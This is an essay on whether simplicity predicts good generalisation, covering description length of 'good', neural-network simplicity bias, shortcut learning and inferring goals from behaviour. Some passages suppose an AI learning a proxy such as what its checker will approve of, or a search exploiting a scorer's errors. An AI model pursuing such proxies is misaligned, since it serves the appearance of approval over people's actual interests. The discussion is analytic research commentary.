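Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend beyond concepts built from yes/no features. If people instead store examples and compare new objects with them, as many psychologists thought, there may be no formula to measure. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, noted that researchers usually assume the basic operations of thought in advance, and looked for an empirical basis for choosing them.

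*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) goes further, arguing that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. On this view, people prefer a "simpler" hypothesis only when it is also easier to process, and a useful measure of complexity has to start from the operations that real learners have. Feldman's data are compatible with this view, since his formulas may predict difficulty because "and", "or" and "not" happen to be close to those operations.

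None of this shows that short rules are more likely to be true. Feldman's participants had already seen the correct label of every amoeba, so his experiment measured how well they learned a complete classification, not how they chose between rules that disagree about new cases. The experiments do support the idea that people share much of their inductive bias. McDowell thought this shared bias explained how a pupil continues a series correctly.

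### How long "good" is for a particular reader

The length of "good" also depends on what the reader already knows. Let K(G) be the length of the shortest program that classifies outcomes as good or not, and let K(G | H) be the length when a full description of human concepts, H, comes free. The second quantity is a conditional complexity, and the two are related by

K(G) ≤ K(H) + K(G | H) + a small constant.

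Suppose K(G) is a million bits, and "do what's best for humanity" is enough to identify the category for a reader who has H. The phrase takes 216 bits in ordinary text, so nearly all of the rest must come from H. A library's catalogue number works the same way. Twenty bits can single out one book among a million, but they don't contain the book's text and are useless to someone without access to the library.

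Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* suggests a test of whether a phrase points to something in this way. He imagines explaining the sequence 0101010101 to a friend by saying that a witch down the street made it. The explanation is short, but the friend can't work out the sequence from it, so the message still has to spell the sequence out in full. By the same test, "good" is a short description only for a reader who can use the word to reproduce the verdicts that people would give.

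This distinction allows both sides to be right, because their claims concern different quantities. K(G) can be enormous, as Yudkowsky says, and a machine without human concepts may need a message too long for anyone to write, even if Hibbard and Barnett are right that a machine with those concepts needs only a short one. For systems that have learned from a great deal of human writing, the length of the shorter message is the relevant quantity, which favours Hibbard and Barnett's reply. If 216 bits are enough, the Occam bound requires about 1,500 random examples instead of 7 million for an error of at most 10 per cent, provided the learner acquired its concepts before it saw the labels.

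It also weakens the claim that the simplest classifier consistent with the examples will be the wrong one. In a language of pixels, "has the shape of a smile" is probably much shorter than "is a happy person", but a reader with human concepts may have short descriptions of both. However, such a reader also has short descriptions of close rivals to "good", like "what people say is good" or "what the person checking my answers will approve of". These differ from "good" by a few words at most, so a preference for short descriptions hardly separates them. A short description also doesn't make a machine act on the category, as Yudkowsky replied to Barnett.

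How long a description of "good" must be for a given learner is partly an empirical question, and neither Yudkowsky nor Barnett measured it. An experimenter could fix the learner, give it a short instruction, and present a series of new cases. For each case, the learner would give a probability for each possible verdict and then be shown people's actual verdict. The number of bits needed to convey all the verdicts to that learner is the length of the instruction in bits plus, for each case, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual verdict.

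A plain list of 10,000 yes/no verdicts takes 10,000 bits. If the learner gave every correct verdict a probability of 95 per cent, encoding the verdicts would take about 740 bits, and adding a 216-bit instruction would bring the total to about 956 bits. The experimenter could try other instructions and keep the one with the lowest total. That total is only an upper limit on the lowest possible one, because a better instruction might always exist.

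How the total grows would be as informative as its size. If the amount added by each new case fell towards zero, the learner would have found the pattern, and the total would put an upper limit on the length of the pattern's description for this learner. If the amount stayed level, either the learner would be missing part of the category or people would be disagreeing, and asking several people about each case would help to tell which. Running the same test with "cat" and with "what people say is good" would show whether the description of "good" is unusually long. The series would need plenty of cases that "good" and its rival categories classify differently, since otherwise a learner that had picked up the wrong category could score just as well.

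## Evidence from neural networks that fit their data perfectly

Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples and fit every example, yet still label new cases accurately. Many researchers attribute this to a preference for simple classifiers. If they are right, this preference improves accuracy in practice, whether or not it has a philosophical justification.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to the total. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and changing them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a few examples.

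### Fitting random labels

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones and trained popular neural networks on the result. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also predicted the labels of new images well.

These networks fitted arbitrary labels, which a class with low capacity can't do, so training must be able to reach more than a small part of what a network can express. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation, and predictions became only slightly worse. The training procedure was therefore neither restricted to a small class nor giving up fit for simplicity, which are the two ways to get a guarantee in the classical theory.

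When labels are noisy, no theorem can guarantee that a classifier that fits the training data perfectly has a true error close to its training error. If even the best possible classifier gets 10 per cent of new cases wrong, a network with zero training error must have a true error of at least 10 per cent, however large the sample.

In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a related effect called double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new cases fell and then rose, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. The error peaked at about the size where the model could just fit all the training data, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the effect back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a simple linear model, so it is not limited to neural networks.

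The usual explanation is that at the peak, hardly any setting of the weights fits the data, so training ends at one of those few, whether or not it is smooth. A larger model has many settings that fit, and training can end at a smoother one. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Bartlett and colleagues found in 2021 that such a fit can be the sum of a smooth part that makes useful predictions and narrow spikes that fit the noisy examples but hardly affect predictions on new cases. These explanations all depend on training favoring some classifiers over others that fit the data equally well.

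### Weakening the preference for simplicity

It is hard to test whether this preference causes good predictions, because researchers usually can't change it much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used objects with seven yes/no features, which gives 128 kinds of object and 2¹²⁸ classifiers, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and could express all of these classifiers.

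Before any training, the researchers drew random weights for the network 100 million times and recorded which classifier each draw produced. A classifier's prior probability is the chance that random weights will produce it. They measured a classifier's complexity by writing its 128 labels in a row and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which, like zip compression, gives a low value to a row with repeated patterns. With weights of an ordinary size, individual simple classifiers appeared far more often than individual complex ones.

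Mingard and colleagues compared two versions of a network that used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. The random weights had a standard deviation of 1 in one version and 8 in the other. Both versions had the same architecture, so they could express the same classifiers, but the one with larger weights was less strongly biased toward simple ones. When the weights of a tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the output becomes erratic.

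They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 kinds and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ classifiers fit any such training set perfectly. For comparison, an unbiased learner that picks one of these at random did no better than guessing, as the grower would with the 256 consistent fruit rules. When the correct rule was simple, the version with the stronger preference made far fewer errors than the other. Over 1,000 random starts, it typically settled on a classifier simpler than the correct one, while the other typically settled on a more complex one. The difference shrank as the correct rule became more complex, and both versions did badly on very complex rules.

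Mingard and colleagues estimate that the version with large weights, despite its weaker preference for simplicity, still produced each of the simplest classifiers about 10²⁵ times as often as the average classifier. That wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex classifiers. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of classifiers. If each bit also halves the probability of each classifier, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. The version with ordinary weights had a prior close to this.

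A slightly weaker preference for simplicity has a very different result. If each additional bit divides a classifier's probability by 1.87 instead of 2, a classifier that is 100 bits simpler than another is about 10²⁷ times as likely. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many classifiers at the more complex level, so that level as a whole is about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler one. A learner with this prior will usually find a complex classifier that fits.

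In another test, with 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues discarded every classifier above a chosen level of complexity. When this limit was below the complexity of the correct rule, the learners usually couldn't fit the data. All three did best when the limit matched the correct rule's complexity. As the limit rose above that, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, as expected from the union bound, but the error of the learner with the strong preference hardly changed. A strong enough preference can therefore have the same effect as restricting the class.

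Changing the size of the weights might also affect the training process, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the prior is responsible. Mingard and colleagues checked this by predicting the results of training from the prior. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the most accurate classifiers at that level would fit the training data. These predictions closely matched the complexity of the classifiers that gradient descent found. In these small networks, most of the preference seems to exist before training.

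Wilson cites two studies that support this for larger networks. Geiping and colleagues trained a network on the whole data set at every step, which removes the randomness of the usual method, and it predicted nearly as well. Chiang and colleagues guessed weights until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks were competitive with trained ones.

Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories. Predictions got worse as the initial weights or the number of layers increased. When they corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST labels, which makes the correct pattern more complex, the advantage of a stronger preference for simple classifiers shrank again. They couldn't repeat the full calculation for images because there are too many possible classifiers.

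This is good evidence that networks are biased toward simple rules and that this bias helps when the correct rule is simple. By the no-free-lunch theorems, all three learners would do equally badly on average over all possible rules, so the experiment can't show that a bias toward simplicity suits real problems in general. Mingard and colleagues address only why large networks predict well at all. They treat why some designs do better than others as a separate question, and they expect the features that a network learns during training to matter there.

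### Flexible models and compressed networks

Wilson argues that the success of large networks was never a mystery. In his view, a learner needs only a very flexible class of classifiers and a preference for simple ones within it. He calls this preference bias a soft inductive bias.

His main example is fitting a curve with a polynomial. The learner penalises high powers of x more than low ones, rather than excluding them. If w_j is the coefficient of x^j, the penalty is the sum of γ^j × w_j², where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. The learner therefore uses high powers only when it needs them to fit the data.

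Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial was at least as good as the others at every sample size. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise perfectly and still produce a reasonable curve for structured data. Nobody finds this mysterious, although the networks in the random-label experiment behave in much the same way.

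He also argues that such cases fall under an old theorem, the Occam bound for classifiers that make some errors on the training data, with a prior fixed in advance in place of the code. To apply it, a researcher trains a network, measures its training error, compresses it, and uses the size of the compressed file as the description length. The number of weights doesn't enter the formula, so even an enormous network can have a useful guarantee if it compresses well.

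*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first useful limits of this kind for networks of a practical size, but described them as "far from tight". Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved them considerably. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, let training change a network only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions. They then rounded the numbers that describe those changes to a few shared values and gave the common values shorter codes. The table lists their limits on true error at 95 per cent confidence:

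| Data set | Error from guessing | Limit, prior fixed before any data | Limit, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson quotes an error bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10, which he calls "fairly respectable". This bound comes from the last column, where the researchers first trained a network on part of the data and then used it as the starting point, or prior, for describing the final network. This is legitimate because the prior was fixed before the rest of the data was used. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds don't explain why networks predict well, because nearly all the learning happens while the prior is being built, and the theorem doesn't cover that stage.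 They got comparable bounds by simply testing the first network on the remaining data.

The other column is more informative. The best compressed network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, or roughly 3,100 bits. Listing the labels of all 60,000 training images would take about 199,000 bits, so the network was about a sixtieth as long as the labels it mostly reproduced. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, any network that fitted them was larger than the training data, and the limit rose to 100 per cent. Description length therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues had required of any explanation. Capacity does not, because it is the same in both cases.

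Pretraining can also shorten a network's description. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, their upper limit on the error rate for CIFAR-10 fell from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent. This is a practical case of conditional complexity, because the length of the description doesn't include the information already in the pretrained network.

These limits were tighter for smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to predict better. Wilson replies that newer limits, including some for language models with billions of weights, can become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can compress into smaller files. He calls the reason for this a fascinating open question.

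Wilson says that the choice of programming language hardly matters, because a translator between languages takes at most some kilobytes and modern data sets can take terabytes. But the whole description of the MNIST network takes less than half a kilobyte. Adding one kilobyte would raise the complexity penalty in the simple formula from about 13 to about 26 percentage points.

### Tasks that reward more complex functions

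If networks succeed because they prefer simple functions, changing that preference should usually make them worse. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this on more than 20 data sets by letting a computer design the activation function. The standard activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work had found that it contributes much of the simplicity bias.

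Teney and colleagues represented each new activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. They trained a fresh network with the current curve, measured its errors on data held back from training, adjusted the curve to reduce those errors, and started again. This procedure did not directly reward simplicity or complexity. Afterwards, they measured each network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along a straight line between two training examples.

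On four standard image classification data sets, the new activation functions brought little improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended with a smooth version very similar to one already in wide use. The new functions gave clear gains on a second task with the same images, where the network had to output the quantity 7 for a picture of a seven instead of choosing among ten labels. Accuracy was lower on this task, and the more complex networks were more accurate, which had not been true for ordinary classification.

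Teney and colleagues next tested networks on 16 tabular data sets, whose columns hold things like dates and categories. Standard networks often did worse on these than decision trees. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and networks with a separate learned curve for each column did better still, sometimes beating the trees. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and simple functions worked best on some.

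They also studied shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to accompany the correct label in the training data. Different activation functions led networks to use different features of the images. A preference for simplicity can be harmful when such shortcuts are available, and *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved.

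These results are strong evidence against the view that the usual preference is best for every task. They are weaker evidence that complexity itself affects accuracy, because tuning each curve for accuracy probably changed more than the level of complexity. On one set of images, networks with equal complexity but different activation functions differed in accuracy.

The interpretation of these results also depends on what "simple" means. Suppose a shop opens only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. If a table numbers the days from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), the correct label changes five times across the week. The rule is therefore complex by Teney and colleagues' measure, but it takes only a few words to state. A network biased toward smooth functions may have difficulty learning it, while a learner biased toward short programs would find it easily. Teney and colleagues' findings count against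 a universal preference for smooth functions, but supporters of short programs could still claim that their preference is consistent with the findings. To make this claim testable, they would have to choose the measure of simplicity before seeing which networks did best.

Choosing a complexity measure is difficult even for images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* studied CLIP, a family of large models that match images with text. When the researchers smoothed one model's activation function in steps, a measure like Teney and colleagues' stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A new measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The best strength of the preference for simplicity again depended on the task. For example, more complex models better resisted tiny image changes designed to fool them.

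### Whether "simplicity" fills a gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations like Wilson's and Mingard's rely on an inference that no theorem supports. The inference is that a single classifier will predict well because it is simple, for example because it has a short description or a smooth shape. The classical theorems instead connect the capacity of a whole class to the gap between training error and true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling such properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like an application of Occam's razor.

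Suppose the grower trains a network that tends to learn "soft" rather than the switching rule. The neighbour could add a step to the same network that reverses its output for fruit from the new orchard. The two systems have the same capacity and equally strong tendencies to learn certain rules, but the neighbour's system tends to learn the switching rule. The strength of such a tendency therefore can't explain success unless the rules it favours also suit the problem.

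Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image, normally predict better on CIFAR-10 than plain networks with the same number of weights. When Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the images, the convolutional network lost this advantage and became much harder to compress. The plain network was unaffected because its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours.

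The weighted Occam bound looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing, because it limits each classifier's error separately. They respond in two footnotes that Wilson's theorem is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on program length, so it may be a case of regularisation, which the classical theory already covers. They add that the compression bounds are tight only when the classifiers that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues say these classifiers are short because real data has a "tremendous amount of structure", which is an assumption about the problems that learners face.

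The second point is right about simplicity. Shalizi's list of enormous rules showed that the bound works for any classifier that had a high weight beforehand, whether or not it is simple. The limits for networks also take the design of the network as given and count only what training adds, so they leave out any knowledge of images that the designers built into it.

But Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to draw the contrast between classes and single classifiers too sharply. Anyone can measure a compressed network's file size, so nobody has to assume that it is short. If it is short and fits well, the bound on its error holds under the usual conditions, whatever structure the world has. The assumption about structure is needed only to explain why a short network fits the data. Similarly, in the classical theory, low capacity makes training error a reliable guide to error on new data but doesn't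 make training error low.

Compressing the networks in the experiments worsened their fit to the training data, so the compressed networks are different classifiers from the ones that fit perfectly. Lotfi and colleagues say it is unclear how far the limits for compressed networks carry over to the originals. The limits are also loose. With a prior fixed before seeing any data, the upper limit on the error rate for CIFAR-10 is 58.2 per cent, while good networks mislabel only a few per cent of the images. The bound explains why a network that compresses well should do much better than guessing, but it leaves most of the actual accuracy unexplained.

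### A simple world, simple data or local assumptions

Something about real problems must make the networks' preferences suitable. Sterkenburg and colleagues compare three proposals, without endorsing any of them.

One possible reason to prefer simpler classifiers is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposed in 2025 that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that inquiry has to start from some such principle. Wilson takes a similarly broad view of data. He thinks that real data sets tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that networks favour classifiers with the same property. As evidence, he points out that a single type of network, the transformer, now handles many kinds of data that used to need specialised designs, and that a language model trained on text made competitive forecasts of numerical series.

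Sterkenburg and colleagues find the claim that the world is simple too strong to accept in such general form. They add that the success of machine learning can't be both the evidence for this claim and explained by it. This objection is fair if that success is the only evidence. But researchers can also measure how well data compress without training a classifier, which would provide some independent support.

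Another proposal is that people make the data simple when they decide what to record, standardise the measurements, discard unclear cases and choose the categories. A data set may then contain simple patterns that nobody put there deliberately, even if the phenomenon behind it is messy. This could apply to CIFAR-10, in which every image is the same size and belongs to exactly one of ten familiar categories. It applies less well to text from the internet, which developers collect in bulk with relatively little preparation.

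The third proposal is to replace a general explanation with assumptions that hold in particular fields. In 2025 the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued that natural images have a characteristic statistical structure, including correlations among many pixels at once and similar patterns at different scales. They think deep networks succeed on images because the networks are good at finding this structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether this ability should count as a preference for simplicity.

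Teney and colleagues found that image classification and tabular data call for different strengths of preference for smoothness. This favours local assumptions, at least about smoothness. The success of transformers across so many fields favours a more general assumption. These findings are compatible if real data share a weak tendency towards short descriptions, while the best kind of smoothness varies from field to field.

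Researchers could help decide between the proposals by repeating Mingard and colleagues' comparison in many fields, varying the strength of the preference while keeping the capacity fixed. They would have to choose a measure beforehand and use it to predict which networks will do best, so that they could not pick a convenient one afterwards. If a single measure and strength worked in nearly every field, that would support a general explanation, while needing different ones for each field would support local assumptions.

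Researchers could test whether people make the data simple by comparing two data sets about the same phenomenon, one carefully curated and one nearly raw. If curation makes the data simple, a preference for simplicity should help much less on the raw data, even after allowing for noise in the labels. If the preference helps about as much on both, the simplicity probably comes from the phenomenon.

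A further experiment could test whether neural networks succeed because they prefer simple rules or only because their preference is strong. Researchers could attach fixed devices, like the neighbour's, to a network so that it prefers an equally small set of rules that are complex by the chosen measure. If simplicity matters, such a network should do badly on most real tasks. If many of these altered networks did as well as the original, the success of neural networks would have little to do with simplicity.

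## New cases unlike the training data

All the guarantees so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. The Occam bound for the grower's random sample of 200 old-orchard fruits limited the true error of "soft" to 4.0 per cent, but only for the mixture of fruit the sample came from.

The guarantee weakens as the mixture of fruit changes. If no kind of fruit is more than w times as common in the new supply as in the old, a classifier's error rate on the new supply is at most w times its old error rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the old supply came from the new orchard. If that share rises to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, w is 10, and the limit on the error rate of "soft" rises to 40 per cent. If all the fruit comes from the new orchard, w is 100 and the limit is useless. If the old supply contained no new-orchard fruit, no value of w is large enough. Testing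 more old-orchard fruit wouldn't help then, because it can't distinguish "soft" from the switching rule.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that even the slightest difference in context removes any statistical guarantee. This is too strong for small changes in proportions, where w stays close to 1. But it is right about kinds of object that the training source never produced, which are the ones he worries about.

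### The tank detector that learned the weather

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a well-known story, though he says he never found an original source and it may not be true. In his version, US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly labelled 100 more photographs that the researchers had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-back photographs couldn't reveal this because they had the same difference in weather.

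The story of the neural network trained to detect tanks probably isn't true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects dozens of versions, which differ on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network learns clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. The earliest printed version in the essay is from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in an article. Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search, considered a widely used data set as the origin but ruled it out because the story was already in the 1992 article.

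The most likely origin is a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about 50 years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had confirmed this. The essay connects his memory with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962–63. According to Kanal, it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Their group's methods included a step that removed overall brightness from the images, so Fredkin's explanation may not have been possible.

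The essay's author thinks such failures happen but are less common than people claim. Modern training often deliberately varies the brightness of images, and large data sets come from many cameras and places. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, the score of a classifier that learned "car" from one collection of images fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another collection, a substantial loss but far from total failure. The famous network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background did so because researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

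### Shortcuts in experiments

Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it as reliance on a feature that adds information about the label during training but not once the classifier is in use. Read strictly, this definition excludes cases in which the intended feature already predicts every training label, because a shortcut then adds no information. Those cases are the hardest for a learner, because the training data give no reason to prefer either feature.

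Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard networks on 50,000 images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was always a zero and the photograph a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the photograph a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks labelled new images of this kind perfectly. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The networks could have learned the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the photographs alone.

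Shah and colleagues also used artificial data, which let them define simplicity exactly. A feature is simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. When one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the labels perfectly, a network used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature predicted only 95 per cent of labels, while each complex feature predicted them all. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of new cases right. They reached 100 per cent when that feature was removed. So a preference for simplicity can reduce accuracy even when the new cases come from the same source as the training data.

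These data sets were deliberately extreme, and networks don't inevitably behave this way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs and reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, changing the activation function also changed which features networks used.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) gives a more natural example from medicine. It examines networks that classify tissue from infrared images, in which every point has a spectrum that reflects its chemistry. The spectra alone gave an average accuracy of 82.6 per cent on the training data and 76.0 per cent on test data. To do better, a network would have to combine the spectra with the shapes in the tissue, which is harder to learn and helps with only a small fraction of the cases. Training accuracy continued to rise,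 but test accuracy levelled off. The spectrum was an easy feature to learn and, unlike the weather in the tank story, a real sign of disease, but the networks relied on it too much.

### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict when a network will stop using a shortcut. They model the network as a two-part MDL learner, which picks the rule with the smallest total number of bits. The bits needed to describe a rule are fixed, but the bits needed to correct its predictions grow with the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per example to correct, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no correction. The shortcut has the smaller total up to 5,000 examples, and the intended rule has the smaller total beyond that. If the shortcut also needs no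 correction, as in Shah's images, the learner never switches.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to say whether a digit was above or below five, but the digit's colour was also correlated with the answer. With little training data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. When colour was made less reliable, they switched with less data, as predicted.

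In a second experiment, each image had a small pattern of pixels at its edge that helped to predict the label in the training data. Using this feature required memorising many separate patterns, so it was more complex than the digit's shape. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the shape, and those trained on a great deal of data switched to the patterns. The preference for simplicity therefore kept the networks from relying on a misleading feature here, but not once they had enough data. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

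This is good evidence that the trade-off between a rule's length and its fit to the data determines which feature a network uses, at least in small problems with separable features. But Marty and colleagues measured a rule's length by how much data this kind of network needed to learn it, so the result doesn't show that networks tend to learn short programs in general. It does suggest that pretraining could shorten the description of the intended rule and so let a network give up a shortcut with less data.

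### Hiding the shortcut

Yang and colleagues studied a different remedy, hiding irrelevant information from the learner. They trained small language models to work out nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. An ordinary model reads a record of every step so far, while a recursive model starts an empty record for each subproblem, reads only that record, and passes back only the answer.

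Both kinds of model trained on the same calculations, all below a certain length, and both were almost perfect on new ones below that length. They differed greatly on longer ones:

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Model that reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
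| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible answers, guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. To find out what the ordinary models had learned, Yang and colleagues added six shortcuts to the training data, then tested the models on cases where the shortcuts no longer predicted the correct answer. In one, an intermediate result always equalled the final answer during training. When the two no longer always matched, the ordinary model gave the intermediate result 92.7 per cent of the time and was right only 7.0 per cent of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3 per cent of the time.

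They also proved that a rule of any length that fits the training data and depends only on the subproblem will stay correct on every subproblem that appeared in training, whatever surrounds it. This guarantees nothing about new subproblems. They also proved that if a rule reads everything and is shorter than every rule that fits by reading only the subproblem, it must get at least one training subproblem wrong when it sees that subproblem alone. Otherwise it would itself be a rule that works from the subproblem alone, so it could not be shorter than all such rules.

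So this research only conditionally supports the idea that short rules work outside the training domain. Choosing the shortest rule does no harm on familiar subproblems once designers have hidden the irrelevant information, but without that step it can select a shortcut. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the length of what their networks had learned, so the experiments show that the networks took shortcuts more clearly than they show why.

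Whoever chooses the training data also has to know what to leave out. A grower who leaves out the orchard makes the switching rule impossible to learn, which is a good decision if "soft" is the correct rule but a disastrous one if the switching rule is correct.

### Goals that fit the same behaviour

In these experiments, a few well-chosen test cases show which rule a learner has picked, but even complete knowledge of what people do may not be enough to identify their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a goal and a planning method that turns the goal into actions.

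Any goal at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planning method. Suppose a person drinks coffee every morning. These pairs all predict it:

| Goal | Planning method |
|---|---|
| To enjoy coffee | Fairly sensible, with human biases |
| None, since every outcome is equally good | Drinks coffee whatever the goal is |
| To do exactly what this person does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
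| To avoid doing what this person does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To avoid enjoying coffee | The first method, reversed so that it defeats the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simplicity doesn't reject the strange pairs. A short program can compute the behaviour from a goal and a planning method, so every pair that fits must take at least about as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the middle of the table take hardly more than that, because a few fixed instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. The last pair is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the goal and the method also takes only a few instructions.

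The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, where these instructions are short. In a contrived language, any object could have the shortest description, including the human pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the human pair is considerably more complex than the strange ones. They argue that a realistic account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail, and that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Even without the conjecture, choosing the simplest pair doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

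Despite this result, a machine can still predict what people will do or say, since every pair in the table does that perfectly. But the pairs differ on what counts as helping, and a machine that accepted the last one would take the coffee away. People can infer each other's goals, and they largely agree when they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and which actions are mistakes, and that a machine would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. This is close to McDowell's view that people go on in the same way because they share interests and feelings.

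### Searching for the highest score

New cases can also differ from the training data because someone searched for them. Suppose a classifier scores objects and a machine searches for the object with the highest score. An object can score high because it is good or because the classifier overrates it, so the search selects for both quality and error.

Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. The object with the highest score out of a million then appears to be about 6.9 standard deviations better than average. Half of that is error on average, so the object's expected quality is about 3.4 standard deviations above average, which is still very good. The outcome is much worse if huge errors are more common than huge quality, for instance because the classifier scores a few odd objects far too high. One of those objects then gets the top score, and its quality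 may be no better than average. Searching through more objects makes this more likely. This is why the molecular smiley face matters to Yudkowsky's argument even though nobody would come across one by chance.

Critics reply with the example of computer-generated faces. If a program searches for the image that a face classifier scores highest, the result often looks nothing like a face. Image generators instead learn what faces are typically like and draw samples from that range, and the results look like ordinary people. These critics conclude that a machine can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important, and could choose plans in a similar way.

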